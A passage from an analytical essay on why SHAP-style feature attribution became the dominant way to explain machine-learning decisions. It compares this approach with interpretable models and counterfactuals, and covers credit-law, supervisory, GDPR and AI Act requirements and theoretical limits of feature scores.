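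Organisations liked counterfactuals and expected the public to understand them, but had difficulty producing good ones. The smallest change that reverses a decision may be impossible to make. For example, a search might find that the refused applicant would have got the loan at the age of 45. One healthcare organisation wanted to flag errors in applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, and show people how to correct them. It used the training data to steer the search towards realistic cases, and built a screen where experts could enter further constraints. Feature attribution doesn't require anyone to decide which facts about a person can change.

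The organisation also had to define the "smallest" change. It isn't obvious whether another $10,000 in the bank is a smaller change than two more years of credit history. The free software available at the time didn't help much, because it either worked only for certain types of model or needed access to the model's internals.

People who receive explanations may also find feature scores easier to read. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (*Clinicians' Voice*, 2024) showed 11 Dutch clinicians a bar chart of SHAP scores, a counterfactual, and a model made of short weighted rules. The clinicians tended to prefer the chart, which they could take in at a glance. Counterfactuals took longer, and one clinician asked why anyone should look at one hypothetical patient when there were endless others. Two worried that a long set of rules would be too complicated to use on the spot.

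Two of the clinicians also said they already knew feature scores and might be biased towards them. A method that is already popular therefore has an advantage in a comparison like this. But one clinician found such simple scores hard to believe for a complex decision.

### Why tabular data suits feature scores

In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) sort explanation methods by whether the data are tables, images or text. Of these, only tables have features, their named columns, that mean the same thing in every case. A bank can average the scores for "income" over 10,000 applicants and learn something about its model. The organisation that made the smile detector wanted to do the same for 100 million video frames, but found it pointless to average the heat maps because the same pixel can show a mouth in one frame and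 a window in the next.

A ranking of features was easy to discuss with business staff and auditors because they had often helped to choose the features and agree on their meaning before the model was trained. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies. In finance, model builders went through the list of variables with business staff and asked which ones made sense. In heavily regulated industries, some also worked with auditors on a document explaining what each feature meant and why it posed no legal risk. One consultant found that the top few features in a ranking were usually banal, which was reassuring, and that the fifth or sixth was often something new that the business could act on.

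But rules use the same column names, so names alone can't explain why practitioners chose feature scores. Bodria and colleagues list seven feature-importance methods for tabular data and sixteen methods that produce rules or decision trees, ten of which came with public code. One difference is that SHAP and LIME work on any type of data, while all sixteen rule and tree methods work only on tables. A company with a credit model and a text classifier could use SHAP for both.

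The size of practitioners' models also favored feature attribution. Many tabular models use gradient boosting, in which each small decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A single condition in one tree, such as "income below $50,000", is easy to read. But with 1,000 trees that are ten levels deep, one prediction can depend on 10,000 conditions. MYCIN could print the rules behind its conclusions because it used only a few at a time. A printout of every condition behind a boosted prediction would be faithful but too long to use. Feature attribution reduces those conditions to one score per column.

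### How TreeSHAP made the scores cheap

Software libraries for tree models had ranked features for years. One common ranking counts how often the trees split on each feature, and another adds up how much those splits reduce the model's error. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) show in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* that both can lower a feature's importance when the model starts to rely on it more. The main earlier method for scoring features in a single prediction can do the same. It follows the case down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the expected output at its split.

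Their example is a model of disease risk. In model A, the risk is 80 for a patient with both a fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else. Model B is the same except that it adds 10 for a cough. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average risk is 20 in model A and 25 in model B. The scores for a patient with both symptoms are:

| Model | Method | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
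| A | Earlier method | 20 | 40 |
| A | Shapley values | 30 | 30 |
| B | Earlier method | 40 | 25 |
| B | Shapley values | 30 | 35 |

Model A splits on fever first, so the earlier method attributes the rise in the prediction from 20 to 40 to fever and the rise from 40 to 80 to cough. Model B splits on cough first, because cough has a larger effect in that model. The method then attributes the rise from 25 to 50 to cough and the rise from 50 to 90 to fever. Cough's score drops from 40 to 25 even though its effect has grown. Shapley values avoid this by averaging over both orders.

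The difficulty was the cost. A direct calculation needs the tree's expected output for every possible set of known features. Any single set is easy. When the tree splits on a known feature, the program follows the patient's branch. When it splits on an unknown one, the program follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. But M features have 2^M possible sets, so the work grows in proportion to

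T · L · 2^M,

where T is the number of trees and L is the largest number of leaves in any tree.

The algorithm that Lundberg and colleagues developed, TreeSHAP, goes down each tree once for all the sets together. At each branch, it keeps track of what share of the sets of each size would lead there. It has to separate the sizes because the Shapley formula weights them differently. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect what reaches that leaf, so the amount of bookkeeping depends on the depth of the tree, D. The program then adds up the scores from all the trees. The work now grows in proportion to

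T · L · D².

For a model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of ten levels each, the first formula gives about 10³⁶ steps and the second about 100 million. When Lundberg and colleagues tested TreeSHAP on a model of this size, it explained a prediction in 0.08 seconds. TreeSHAP also doesn't rely on random sampling, so it gives the same scores every time. One practitioner Hong and colleagues interviewed complained that LIME's results changed from run to run, but found SHAP consistent.

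Data scientists could soon get Shapley values from the same software they used to train boosted models. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), an earlier version of the work, connected the method to the popular library XGBoost but left the method's inclusion in released versions of common packages as a future step. By March 2019, when Lundberg and colleagues last revised their paper, both XGBoost and its rival LightGBM had added TreeSHAP to their code.

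Cloud companies made feature scores even easier to get. In November 2019, Google Cloud launched Explainable AI, a service that returned feature attributions for a customer's predictions. Google used the name of the whole field for a product that scored features, as DataRobot had done with "prediction explanations".

### How much did ease and popularity matter?

In a 2026 survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked practitioners why they had chosen their explanation method. Of the 34 respondents, who could give several reasons, 18 (52.9%) said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 (47.1%) said it was popular, and ten (29.4%) cited rigorous research and testing. Only three named compliance with regulations as a goal of producing explanations.

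These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the question was why people had picked a specific method within a class. Someone who chose SHAP over LIME for its documentation may have chosen feature attribution for a different reason. The answers also come from everyone in the group, including those who used concept-based or counterfactual methods. The 24 people who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques, so popularity hadn't led them all to SHAP.

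The sample is also small. Even if the 34 respondents had been chosen at random, the true share who valued ease could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 69%. About 71% worked at universities, and only six people worked in industry. People who had found explanations useful may also have been more likely to reply. About three quarters said their method had helped at least moderately, but Kaur and colleagues had earlier found that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

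The survey's finding that people used what was simple to deploy is more convincing because Bhatt and colleagues found the same thing six years earlier in interviews at mostly different kinds of organisations.

Moshkovitz and colleagues left nine other respondents out of the group of 34 because those nine had used only interpretable models. With them included, 24 of 43 people (56%) had used feature attribution and 18 (42%) had used an interpretable model. Interpretable models were therefore a common alternative, at least among people who answer surveys about explanation. Six of the nine cited rigorous research as a reason for their choice, a much higher share than among the 34.

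### The case for models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that lenders, courts and hospitals should use interpretable models from the start. She disputes the idea that this means giving up accuracy. On tabular data with meaningful columns, she writes, simple models often predict about as well as boosted trees or neural networks if the data has been prepared carefully. She also points out that DARPA's graph of the trade-off between accuracy and explainability was not based on data.

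One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It relies on more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. She compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar error rates.

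Rudin also gives a reason to expect simple models to do well in other fields. A limited amount of data rarely singles out one best model, and many different models may fit it almost equally well. She calls this group of good models the Rashomon set. The larger the set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. This is a theory about whether such a model exists, and finding it can still be a hard computing problem.

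Her other main objection is that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a firm could replace the black box with any explanation that matched it everywhere. This is a strong argument against methods that imitate the model, such as K-LIME. It has less force against exact Shapley values, which don't try to imitate the model; their main weakness is how much they leave out.

Incomplete explanations can also confuse the people who receive them. Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, describe messages in which a credit agency praises a customer for using little credit but warns that having fewer than five accounts looks risky. They consider the messages contradictory. Both could be true of one model, since a customer can open an account and leave it unused. But the messages don't show whether doing that would raise the score, while a customer with the full points table could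 look it up.

Rudin suggests several reasons why companies don't use interpretable models. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers could use a published three-line rule instead. Interpretable models take more computing and subject knowledge, and many organisations have nobody trained to build them. Some people also believe that only a black box can find hidden patterns. Machine-learning toolkits offered little support for interpretable models, while their users could get feature scores for a black box with very little work.

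### The FICO challenge

A 2018 competition tested part of Rudin's argument. FICO (2018) announced the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge that April, with partners including Berkeley, Oxford and MIT. Entrants had to use the FICO dataset from the first section to predict who would repay a home equity credit line, and to explain their predictions. FICO later announced winners from IBM, Duke and New York University.

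IBM's team took first place with a model of two rules, each with three conditions. Its accuracy was 72%, compared with about 74% for the best models of any kind, according to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), IBM's paper on its explanation toolkit. The Duke team, which included Rudin, won a separate recognition award for the points-based model that Chen and colleagues later described in more detail.

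These results support Rudin's claim, but only for data like FICO's, with 23 prepared columns. The gap of two percentage points is small, though it would mean about 200 extra mistakes in 10,000 applications. Some lenders would accept those mistakes in return for a model that fits on an index card.

The judging may have favoured short models. Data scientists who knew the field saw each team's explanations, without the model's predictions, and tried to work out what the model would predict. FICO also considered how long they took. With IBM's entry, they only had to check six conditions. Such judging is a fair test of whether people can follow a model, and it resembles the prediction task that Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed. It doesn't show whether an explanation would help a loan officer catch a bad decision or a borrower improve an application.

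Rudin writes that FICO told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, and that the organisers hadn't expected an interpretable model to be possible. The Duke team's own paper on its entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), says only that FICO didn't necessarily ask for a model that was interpretable as a whole, and suggests that FICO might prefer to keep its formula as a "secret sauce". FICO's announcement of the winners describes the task as creating models that are both highly accurate and explainable, which allows either approach.

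### Why some people still needed post-hoc methods

Some practitioners can't replace the model they have to explain. The credit company that calculated Shapley values was explaining models that its clients had trained, and many financial firms buy models from outside suppliers. A bank can ask its supplier for an interpretable model, but until it gets one, it has to explain the one it bought. Rudin suggests rules aimed at the sellers, either banning black boxes for some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least requiring companies to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task.

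A model can also be hard for anyone to follow even though nothing in it is hidden. Hong and colleagues point to linear models with too many variables and trees with too many branches. Rudin would reply that a good algorithm should find a smaller model. Its success would depend on the problem, and a team with a deadline may not have time to try.

The strongest reply concerns language and image models. Moshkovitz and colleagues, writing with Rudin, still prefer interpretable models where feasible, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how to build an interpretable version of a large language model and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. That reply doesn't apply to a lender whose data has 23 named columns, and lending is one of the areas where feature scores became most common.

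Bhatt and colleagues found that many organisations still used older, simpler models such as logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. They probably did so because these models were easier to interpret. The organisation that made the smile detector combined neural networks with a simple model. To detect drowsy drivers, it trained a separate network for each sign that experts considered important, such as closed eyes or a yawn, and then fitted a simple model to the networks' outputs. The networks were still black boxes, but an engineer could see directly how much each sign had contributed to the final warning.

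## Did laws and regulators require feature scores?

Neither US credit law nor the EU's rules on automated decisions require feature scores. US lenders have to send refused applicants a short list of factors, and scores are a convenient way to choose them. EU law gives people the right to know how a firm reached an automated decision, and the EU's highest court has suggested that something like a counterfactual could be enough. Financial supervisors have come closest to asking for feature scores, but they present SHAP and LIME as options with known faults.

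### What US lenders must tell refused applicants

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over Regulation B from the Federal Reserve Board in 2011. In August 2026, the core of its official commentary on refusal notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, was the same as in the 1980s. A lender must give its real principal reasons but needn't explain how they counted against the applicant. The commentary also keeps the advice about four reasons and the two example methods from the 1982 interpretation.

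Lenders therefore have to list factors, but they don't have to calculate a score for each one. If a loan officer decides by judgement, the reasons are the factors the officer actually reviewed. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, it must name the bankruptcy. If an applicant passes the scorecard and an officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the scorecard used the same factors. For scoring systems, the commentary accepts various methods, including any that gives results "substantially similar" to the two examples.

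Those examples are hard to apply to a complex model because both start from the points an applicant received for each factor, and a model made of a thousand trees doesn't award points. The lender first has to split the model's output among the factors, which is what SHAP does. SHAP looks like a natural successor because it reproduces the 1982 gaps on an additive scorecard, but a lender can't show directly that its results are similar for a model without points, because there are no 1982 results to compare them with.

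The commentary also appears to allow a lender to give a combination of factors as a single reason. The invented lender subtracts 40 points from anyone with both a short residence and a high debt. SHAP assigns 20 points to each factor, and the lender would probably list them separately. Giving "short residence combined with high debt" as one reason would describe the decision more accurately.

### The consumer bureau's guidance on algorithms

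In 2020 the CFPB presented Regulation B as flexible enough for AI. Its blog post *Innovation spotlight* pointed out that lenders could give a reason even if the applicant couldn't see how it related to creditworthiness. That could help lenders whose models had found unexpected patterns. Lenders could also give reasons that weren't on the CFPB's sample forms.

In the post, the Bureau was less confident about the methods for finding the reasons. It noted that the two examples dated from 1982 and that lenders might be uncertain how to apply them to AI models. It also wanted to explore how accurate explanation methods were for deep learning and other complex models, and how to describe interrelated factors to consumers. It didn't recommend SHAP, LIME or any other tool. Instead, it invited lenders to test new kinds of notice, perhaps with interactive features or more information about how they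 made decisions, and offered some legal protection for these trials.

The Bureau took a firmer line in 2022. The National Consumer Law Center's page *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* records the question of whether a lender must still give specific reasons if its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them. The Bureau answered that it must. It later added a notice to the 2020 post, stating that the law doesn't permit lenders to use technology for which they can't provide accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 applied the demand for accurate, specific reasons to the sample forms, so a lender couldn't choose the nearest ready-made phrase if it didn't describe the real reason.

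This position made the accuracy of feature scores a legal matter. If a lender used SHAP to choose the reasons in its letters and the scores misrepresented the model, those reasons could be wrong, and the model's complexity would be no excuse. The lender could test its scores more carefully or switch to a model with a readable points table. Either could satisfy the rule, so even the strict version of the guidance didn't favour feature attribution over interpretable models.

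The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, as the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows. This removed its statements about algorithms, but the commentary still requires accurate reasons. The notice on the archived 2020 post still states the 2022 position and refers readers to the withdrawn circular.

A later rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), amended other parts of the regulation, but it made the reasons given to applicants less useful for challenging discrimination. Regulation B had recognised claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral policy falls more heavily on a protected group. An applicant whose letter named length of residence might have used that reason as a starting point for such a claim. The 2026 rule states that the Act doesn't authorise these claims.

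### What bank and insurance supervisors expected

Bank supervisors want explanations for a different reason. They need to know whether a bank understands its models well enough to avoid large losses or unlawful decisions. The main US text was SR 11-7, guidance on managing the risks of models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, issued it in April 2011, five years before LIME appeared.

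*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, compared SR 11-7 with similar guidance from other countries. Under such guidance, a bank documents a model's theory, assumptions and limitations, and people independent of its developers check whether it is conceptually sound. Under SR 11-7, business staff were also expected to be able to question a model's assumptions when its outputs didn't seem to make sense. If a supplier wouldn't reveal how its model worked, the bank could rely more on comparisons with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which measures how the output responds to changes in the inputs.

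SHAP can help with some of this work. A validator who finds that a mortgage model depends heavily on an applicant's phone number has a good reason to object. But the validator also has to examine the training data, the assumptions and the model's performance, and feature scores can't replace these checks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that many of the guidelines didn't mention explainability, although several of their requirements were hard to meet without it. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates went further than most, telling banks that a supplier's model wasn't fit for purpose unless the banks fully understood it.

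On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical. A bank could use SHAP as one such measure, or it could compare models instead and calculate no feature scores.

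The clearest case of supervisors naming feature attribution as a possible requirement comes from insurance. In a 2025 paper summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers could be allowed to use a complex system on condition that they also use tools "such as Shapley values or LIME". But the association also tells supervisors to recognise the tools' limitations and recommends considering simpler models where the risk is high or the tools are inadequate.

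The association's example for customers is a driver whose premium depended 40% on driving history, 30% on the type of vehicle and 20% on location. These percentages resemble those the credit company in the previous section gave its support staff, except that they don't show the driver whether a factor raised or lowered the premium.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals as the main ways to explain a complex model after training. They warn that such explanations may misrepresent the model, change drastically after small changes to the input, or look plausible when they are wrong. There is also no universally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct. They suggest that a counterfactual may work better for ordinary consumers. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that it would have approved the mortgage if their average debt had been 15% lower.

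They advise regulators to require either interpretable models for critical decisions or sufficiently informative explanations of black boxes, probably from several methods at once. They would also let firms use some models that fell slightly short of the standard, if those models performed much better than simpler ones and had safeguards such as frequent testing and human oversight. A supervisor who followed this advice would treat a page of SHAP scores as one piece of evidence.

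Similar doubts have appeared within the Bank of England, a British supervisor. *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on its staff blog, Bank Underground, examines how an assumption behind popular methods such as SHAP and LIME distorts their explanations. The Bank's survey had found Shapley values in wide use two years earlier, but counting the firms that use a method does not amount to endorsing it.

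### What the GDPR requires

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of those decisions. Article 22 generally protects people from decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A firm can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents, but the person can then ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Recital 71, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the law, adds a right to an explanation of the decision.

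None of these passages mentions factors, weights or counterfactuals. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the passages created a right to have individual decisions explained. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wrote *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* with this law in mind, and proposed a way to explain decisions that didn't require a firm to reveal its model. They suggested that a firm could make the alternative it described realistic by combining changes that tend to occur together, such as a higher income and a different career.

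The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled part of the question in February 2025. A mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she wasn't creditworthy. When the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain, the company argued that the details were a trade secret. It had given CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic data had "equal weighting".

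An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this wasn't enough. Equal weights describe how important the features are, but they don't show which facts about CK had lowered her rating. The information also appeared to be wrong, since it indicated that her credit standing was very good, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she couldn't pay €10 a month.

A Viennese court then appointed an expert to help decide what information the company still had to give her. The expert wanted CK to receive the data behind each factor, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of answers that earned the same value. These would amount to a scorecard with CK's own points marked on it. The company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

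The Viennese court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required a list of information that included the influence of each input on the rating, which is very close to a feature attribution. If the CJEU had accepted the list as a legal minimum, European firms would have had a strong reason to calculate feature scores.

The law didn't require feature scores. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK, the person profiled, had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company had to give it concisely and in plain language, however complex the calculation was. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because most people couldn't follow either. For a profile like CK's, the national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

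This comes close to accepting counterfactuals, but only as one possible answer. The judges also required the explanation to show people which of their data the firm had used. Feature scores can help with that, but, as in the loan example, they don't show how the result would change if the data were different. A firm that sent only the scores would leave out the information the judges gave as an example.

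The CJEU also limited the use of trade secrets. A firm can't refuse all explanation because its model is confidential, and national law can't set a general rule against access. If the firm claims that some information is protected, it must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person can see. A firm can still keep most of its model from the public by disclosing only a short list of factors, but a judge may look at the rest.

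### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them. Article 13 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for those organisations to interpret the output, and to provide instructions for use. It doesn't prescribe an explanation method. A readable points table could meet the requirement, and perhaps a black box with suitable tools could too.

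Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives anyone who suffers a serious adverse effect from a decision based on a listed high-risk system the right to ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the "main elements" of the decision. The right can also cover decisions that a person makes with a system's help, such as when a loan officer relies on a model's rating. The industry federation Leaseurope notes that the high-risk list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness.

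An organisation could easily list the largest feature scores as the main elements of a decision, but that list wouldn't explain the system's role. A refused applicant would need to know whether the bank had followed the rating automatically or an officer had weighed it against other evidence, and SHAP can't show what happened after the model produced its output.

These articles have different starting dates because of an amendment published in July 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the obligations in the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Article 13, now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

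Article 86 is outside those sections. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable, so the right to an explanation appears to have started then. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendment also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether a refused applicant can use the right yet.

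### What both principal reasons and counterfactuals take for granted

US law produces lists of principal reasons, and the CJEU has pointed towards counterfactuals. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, treat the two as related because both highlight a few features and leave out the rest of the model. They think businesses like such explanations because a firm can use a model of any complexity, keep it secret, generate the explanations automatically and offer people something concrete. The explanations also seem to satisfy the law in both the United States and Europe.

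Principal reasons, however, justify a refusal by identifying what counted most against the applicant, while a counterfactual helps the applicant get a different result. Suppose an applicant has a terrible payment record but could qualify by paying off one small loan. The counterfactual might mention only the loan, and the applicant wouldn't learn that the payment record had counted most against them. Barocas and colleagues observe that people rarely discuss, or even recognise, the choice between these explanations. They also point out that it isn't clear whether firms use the two methods described in the Regulation B commentary.

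Both kinds of explanation assume that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Barocas and colleagues use income and time in a job to show the problem. In a version with invented numbers, a lender gives 6 points for each $1,000 of income and 5 points for each month with the current employer. An applicant is 30 points short, so an extra $5,000 of income or another six months in her job would qualify her. But if she leaves her employer of two years for a job that pays $8,000 more, she gains 48 points for income and loses 120 for time in the job. If she stays for three months and gets a $2,500 raise, she gains 15 points for each and qualifies.

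A program that looks for the smallest change also has to compare dollars with months. One solution is to divide each change by how widely the feature varies in the training data. If incomes typically vary by $20,000 and time in a job by 60 months, the two changes are

5,000 / 20,000 = 0.25 and 6 / 60 = 0.10,

so the program recommends waiting. If the lender's past applicants had included many rich people, and incomes varied by $100,000, the change in income would count as only 0.05 and the program would recommend earning more. The applicant's situation is the same in both cases. Barocas and colleagues object that the training data can't show which change is easier for her. Points on a scorecard at least have a common unit, but they don't show how hard it is to earn them either.

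Such explanations also leave out how following them might affect the rest of a person's life. An applicant who works longer hours to raise her income might have to pay more for childcare. They assume that the model won't change, that more of a good thing always helps, and that there are only two possible outcomes. But a lender may retrain its model while the applicant is following its advice, or approve the loan at an interest rate she can't afford.

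A lender could give better advice if it knew more about the applicant, but it would have to collect more private information and decide what was good for her. It could instead offer many explanations and let her choose, but enough of them would reveal the model. If it gives only a few, it can select the ones that suit its interests. Barocas and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, because the law leaves much of the selection to the firm that made the decision.

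### How much of the narrowing did the law cause?

The rules ask for different things, and feature scores meet some of them much better than others.

| Rule or guidance | What a firm has to explain | Would feature scores alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The principal factors behind a refusal | They can supply the factors if they are accurate, but so can other methods |
| US model-risk guidance of 2026 | Whether the model is sound, with no fixed form of explanation | No, though they could be part of the evidence |
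| GDPR, after the 2025 judgment | The procedure and principles applied to a person's data | Doubtful |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | No, because they don't show the system's role |

The law had its strongest influence in US credit. For decades before SHAP existed, lenders had to name a few factors behind a credit denial, and those that replaced a scorecard with a complex model still had to do so. Feature attribution supplied the factors without any change to the denial notice. The law didn't require feature attribution, but it made other explanations, such as a rule, a past case or an account of the model's internal steps, less convenient, because a lender would still have had to extract the factors for the notice.

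Lending rules can't explain why feature scores spread so far beyond lending. Doctors who looked at heat maps of X-rays, for example, didn't need them for notices under Regulation B. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, only 8.8% named compliance as a goal, though the figure could be much higher among banks.

European law had less opportunity to narrow explainability to feature attribution. The GDPR's wording was open enough for Wachter and colleagues to offer counterfactuals as a way to comply, and SHAP had been available for almost eight years by the time the CJEU explained what the right to an explanation meant. Legal uncertainty may still have encouraged firms to buy some kind of explanation tool. This could have favored feature attribution, which the law didn't mention, because it was the easiest kind to get.

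Supervisors seem mostly to have followed what firms were already doing. The insurance supervisors named Shapley values and LIME only in 2025, when the methods were already common. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend that guidance should "reflect industry practices and adapt as these evolve". If regulators do this, a method can enter official guidance because firms already use it, and other firms can then choose it because it is in the guidance.

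There is little sign that authorities have accepted feature scores as sufficient proof of compliance. None of these laws or official texts gives them that status, and the CJEU declined to adopt a list that would have included something similar. Firms may still treat them that way. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang et al., 2026) says that people often take explanations as authoritative accounts of which features mattered in a decision. Examiners do much of their work in private, so some may have accepted a chart of SHAP scores without any public record.

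## Do feature scores answer the questions people use them for?

Feature scores are a poor guide to what a person should change and to what matters outside the model. They are more useful for finding faults in a model, as long as someone checks the suspected faults. On their own, they give little reason to trust a model.

### Telling a person what to change

Suppose a lender's model scores an applicant's risk from 0 to 1 using two facts, whether a bill is overdue and whether a credit card is over its limit. An applicant with both problems gets 1, and one with neither gets 0. At least three models fit this description. The AND model gives a risk of 1 only to people with both problems. The OR model gives it to anyone with at least one. The average model adds one half for each problem.

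Take an applicant with both problems, and use an applicant with neither as the baseline. The Shapley value averages a feature's effect over the two orders in which the features can become known, so each problem's score is

AND: ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = ½

OR: ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½

Average: ½ · ½ + ½ · ½ = ½

The scores are the same under all three models, but the applicant's best course of action isn't.

| Model | Score of each problem | Risk after paying the bill | Risk after fixing both problems |
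|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| OR | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Paying the bill is enough under the AND model, but under the OR model the applicant must also pay down the card. Under the average model, the result depends on the lender's cutoff. An applicant who received only the two scores couldn't tell which case applied to her.

The older method, which changes one feature at a time, gives each problem a score of 1, 0 or ½, depending on the model. These scores are right for someone who plans to make a single change. The zeros that led Štrumbelj and Kononenko to Shapley values are a flaw if the aim is to divide responsibility for the prediction, but they are correct for someone deciding whether to pay one bill, because paying it alone would not change the prediction.

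*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a similar problem affects a large class of methods, those that are complete and linear. Completeness is the requirement that the scores add up, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A method is linear here if a model that adds up separate effects gets the same scores as it would if each effect were scored alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the case.

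The theorem also makes assumptions about the data and the model:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the person's own.
- The baseline includes some values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any way the user might want to test for near the person, and follow simple straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough for this.

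The loan example has only yes/no features, so it illustrates the theorem without being a case of it.

Under these assumptions, for any two ways the model might behave near the person, there are two models that behave in those ways and give the feature the same score. For example, the output could rise with income in one model and fall with income in the other. Any test that tries to tell such models apart from the score alone must satisfy

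specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Here, sensitivity is the test's guaranteed chance of recognising one kind of model, and specificity is its guaranteed chance of recognising the other. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both. A test that guarantees at least a 90% chance of recognising a falling model can guarantee no more than a 10% chance of recognising a rising one, which random guessing could match.

Suppose a model uses only the account balance, rates an applicant with $4,000 at 0.30, and gives an average rating of 0.58. Under completeness, the balance's score must be 0.30 − 0.58 = −0.28. The score would be the same whether the rating was rising or falling at $4,000, as long as the average stayed at 0.58.

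The guarantee has to hold for every model in the family, so the theorem leaves open whether SHAP works on the models people typically train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and chose 20 cases. They used each feature's score to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every test. LIME and the model's plain slope did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but they weren't reliable either. The tests didn't include boosted trees, which many lenders use.

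They propose running the model on the changes in question. In one of their examples, a user wants to know whether small changes to ten features could noticeably affect the output. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, if the output can't change faster than the inputs. A specific question takes far fewer runs. A lender can find out whether paying the bill would help by running the model once with the bill paid. Someone still has to decide which changes are realistic, but the runs show how the model actually responds to them.

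### Could better scores give better advice?

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue that the usual requirements for a good method, including completeness, are too restrictive. They start with models so simple that the right scores seem obvious, then use those scores to build scores for complex models. In the simplest version for two features, a feature's score is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies. In the loan example, with "yes" and "no" weighted equally, each problem scores ½ under AND, 1 under OR and ¾ under the average model. These scores distinguish the models, but they no longer have to add up to the prediction.

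Another remedy is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. Unlike Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, it also includes a positive result for group scores. In the loan example, the list could include an entry for each problem alone and another for the extra effect of having both.

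| Model | Overdue bill | Card over its limit | Extra effect of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Each row still adds up to 1. If the applicant pays the bill, the first and third entries disappear, and the entry for the card is her new risk. The list now fully describes the model, which is practical only because the model is so small. The 23 features in the FICO data would produce 253 pairs and 1,771 groups of three. Someone would have to choose which groups to show, and a bad choice would hide the same information that a single score hides.

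### Finding what matters in the world

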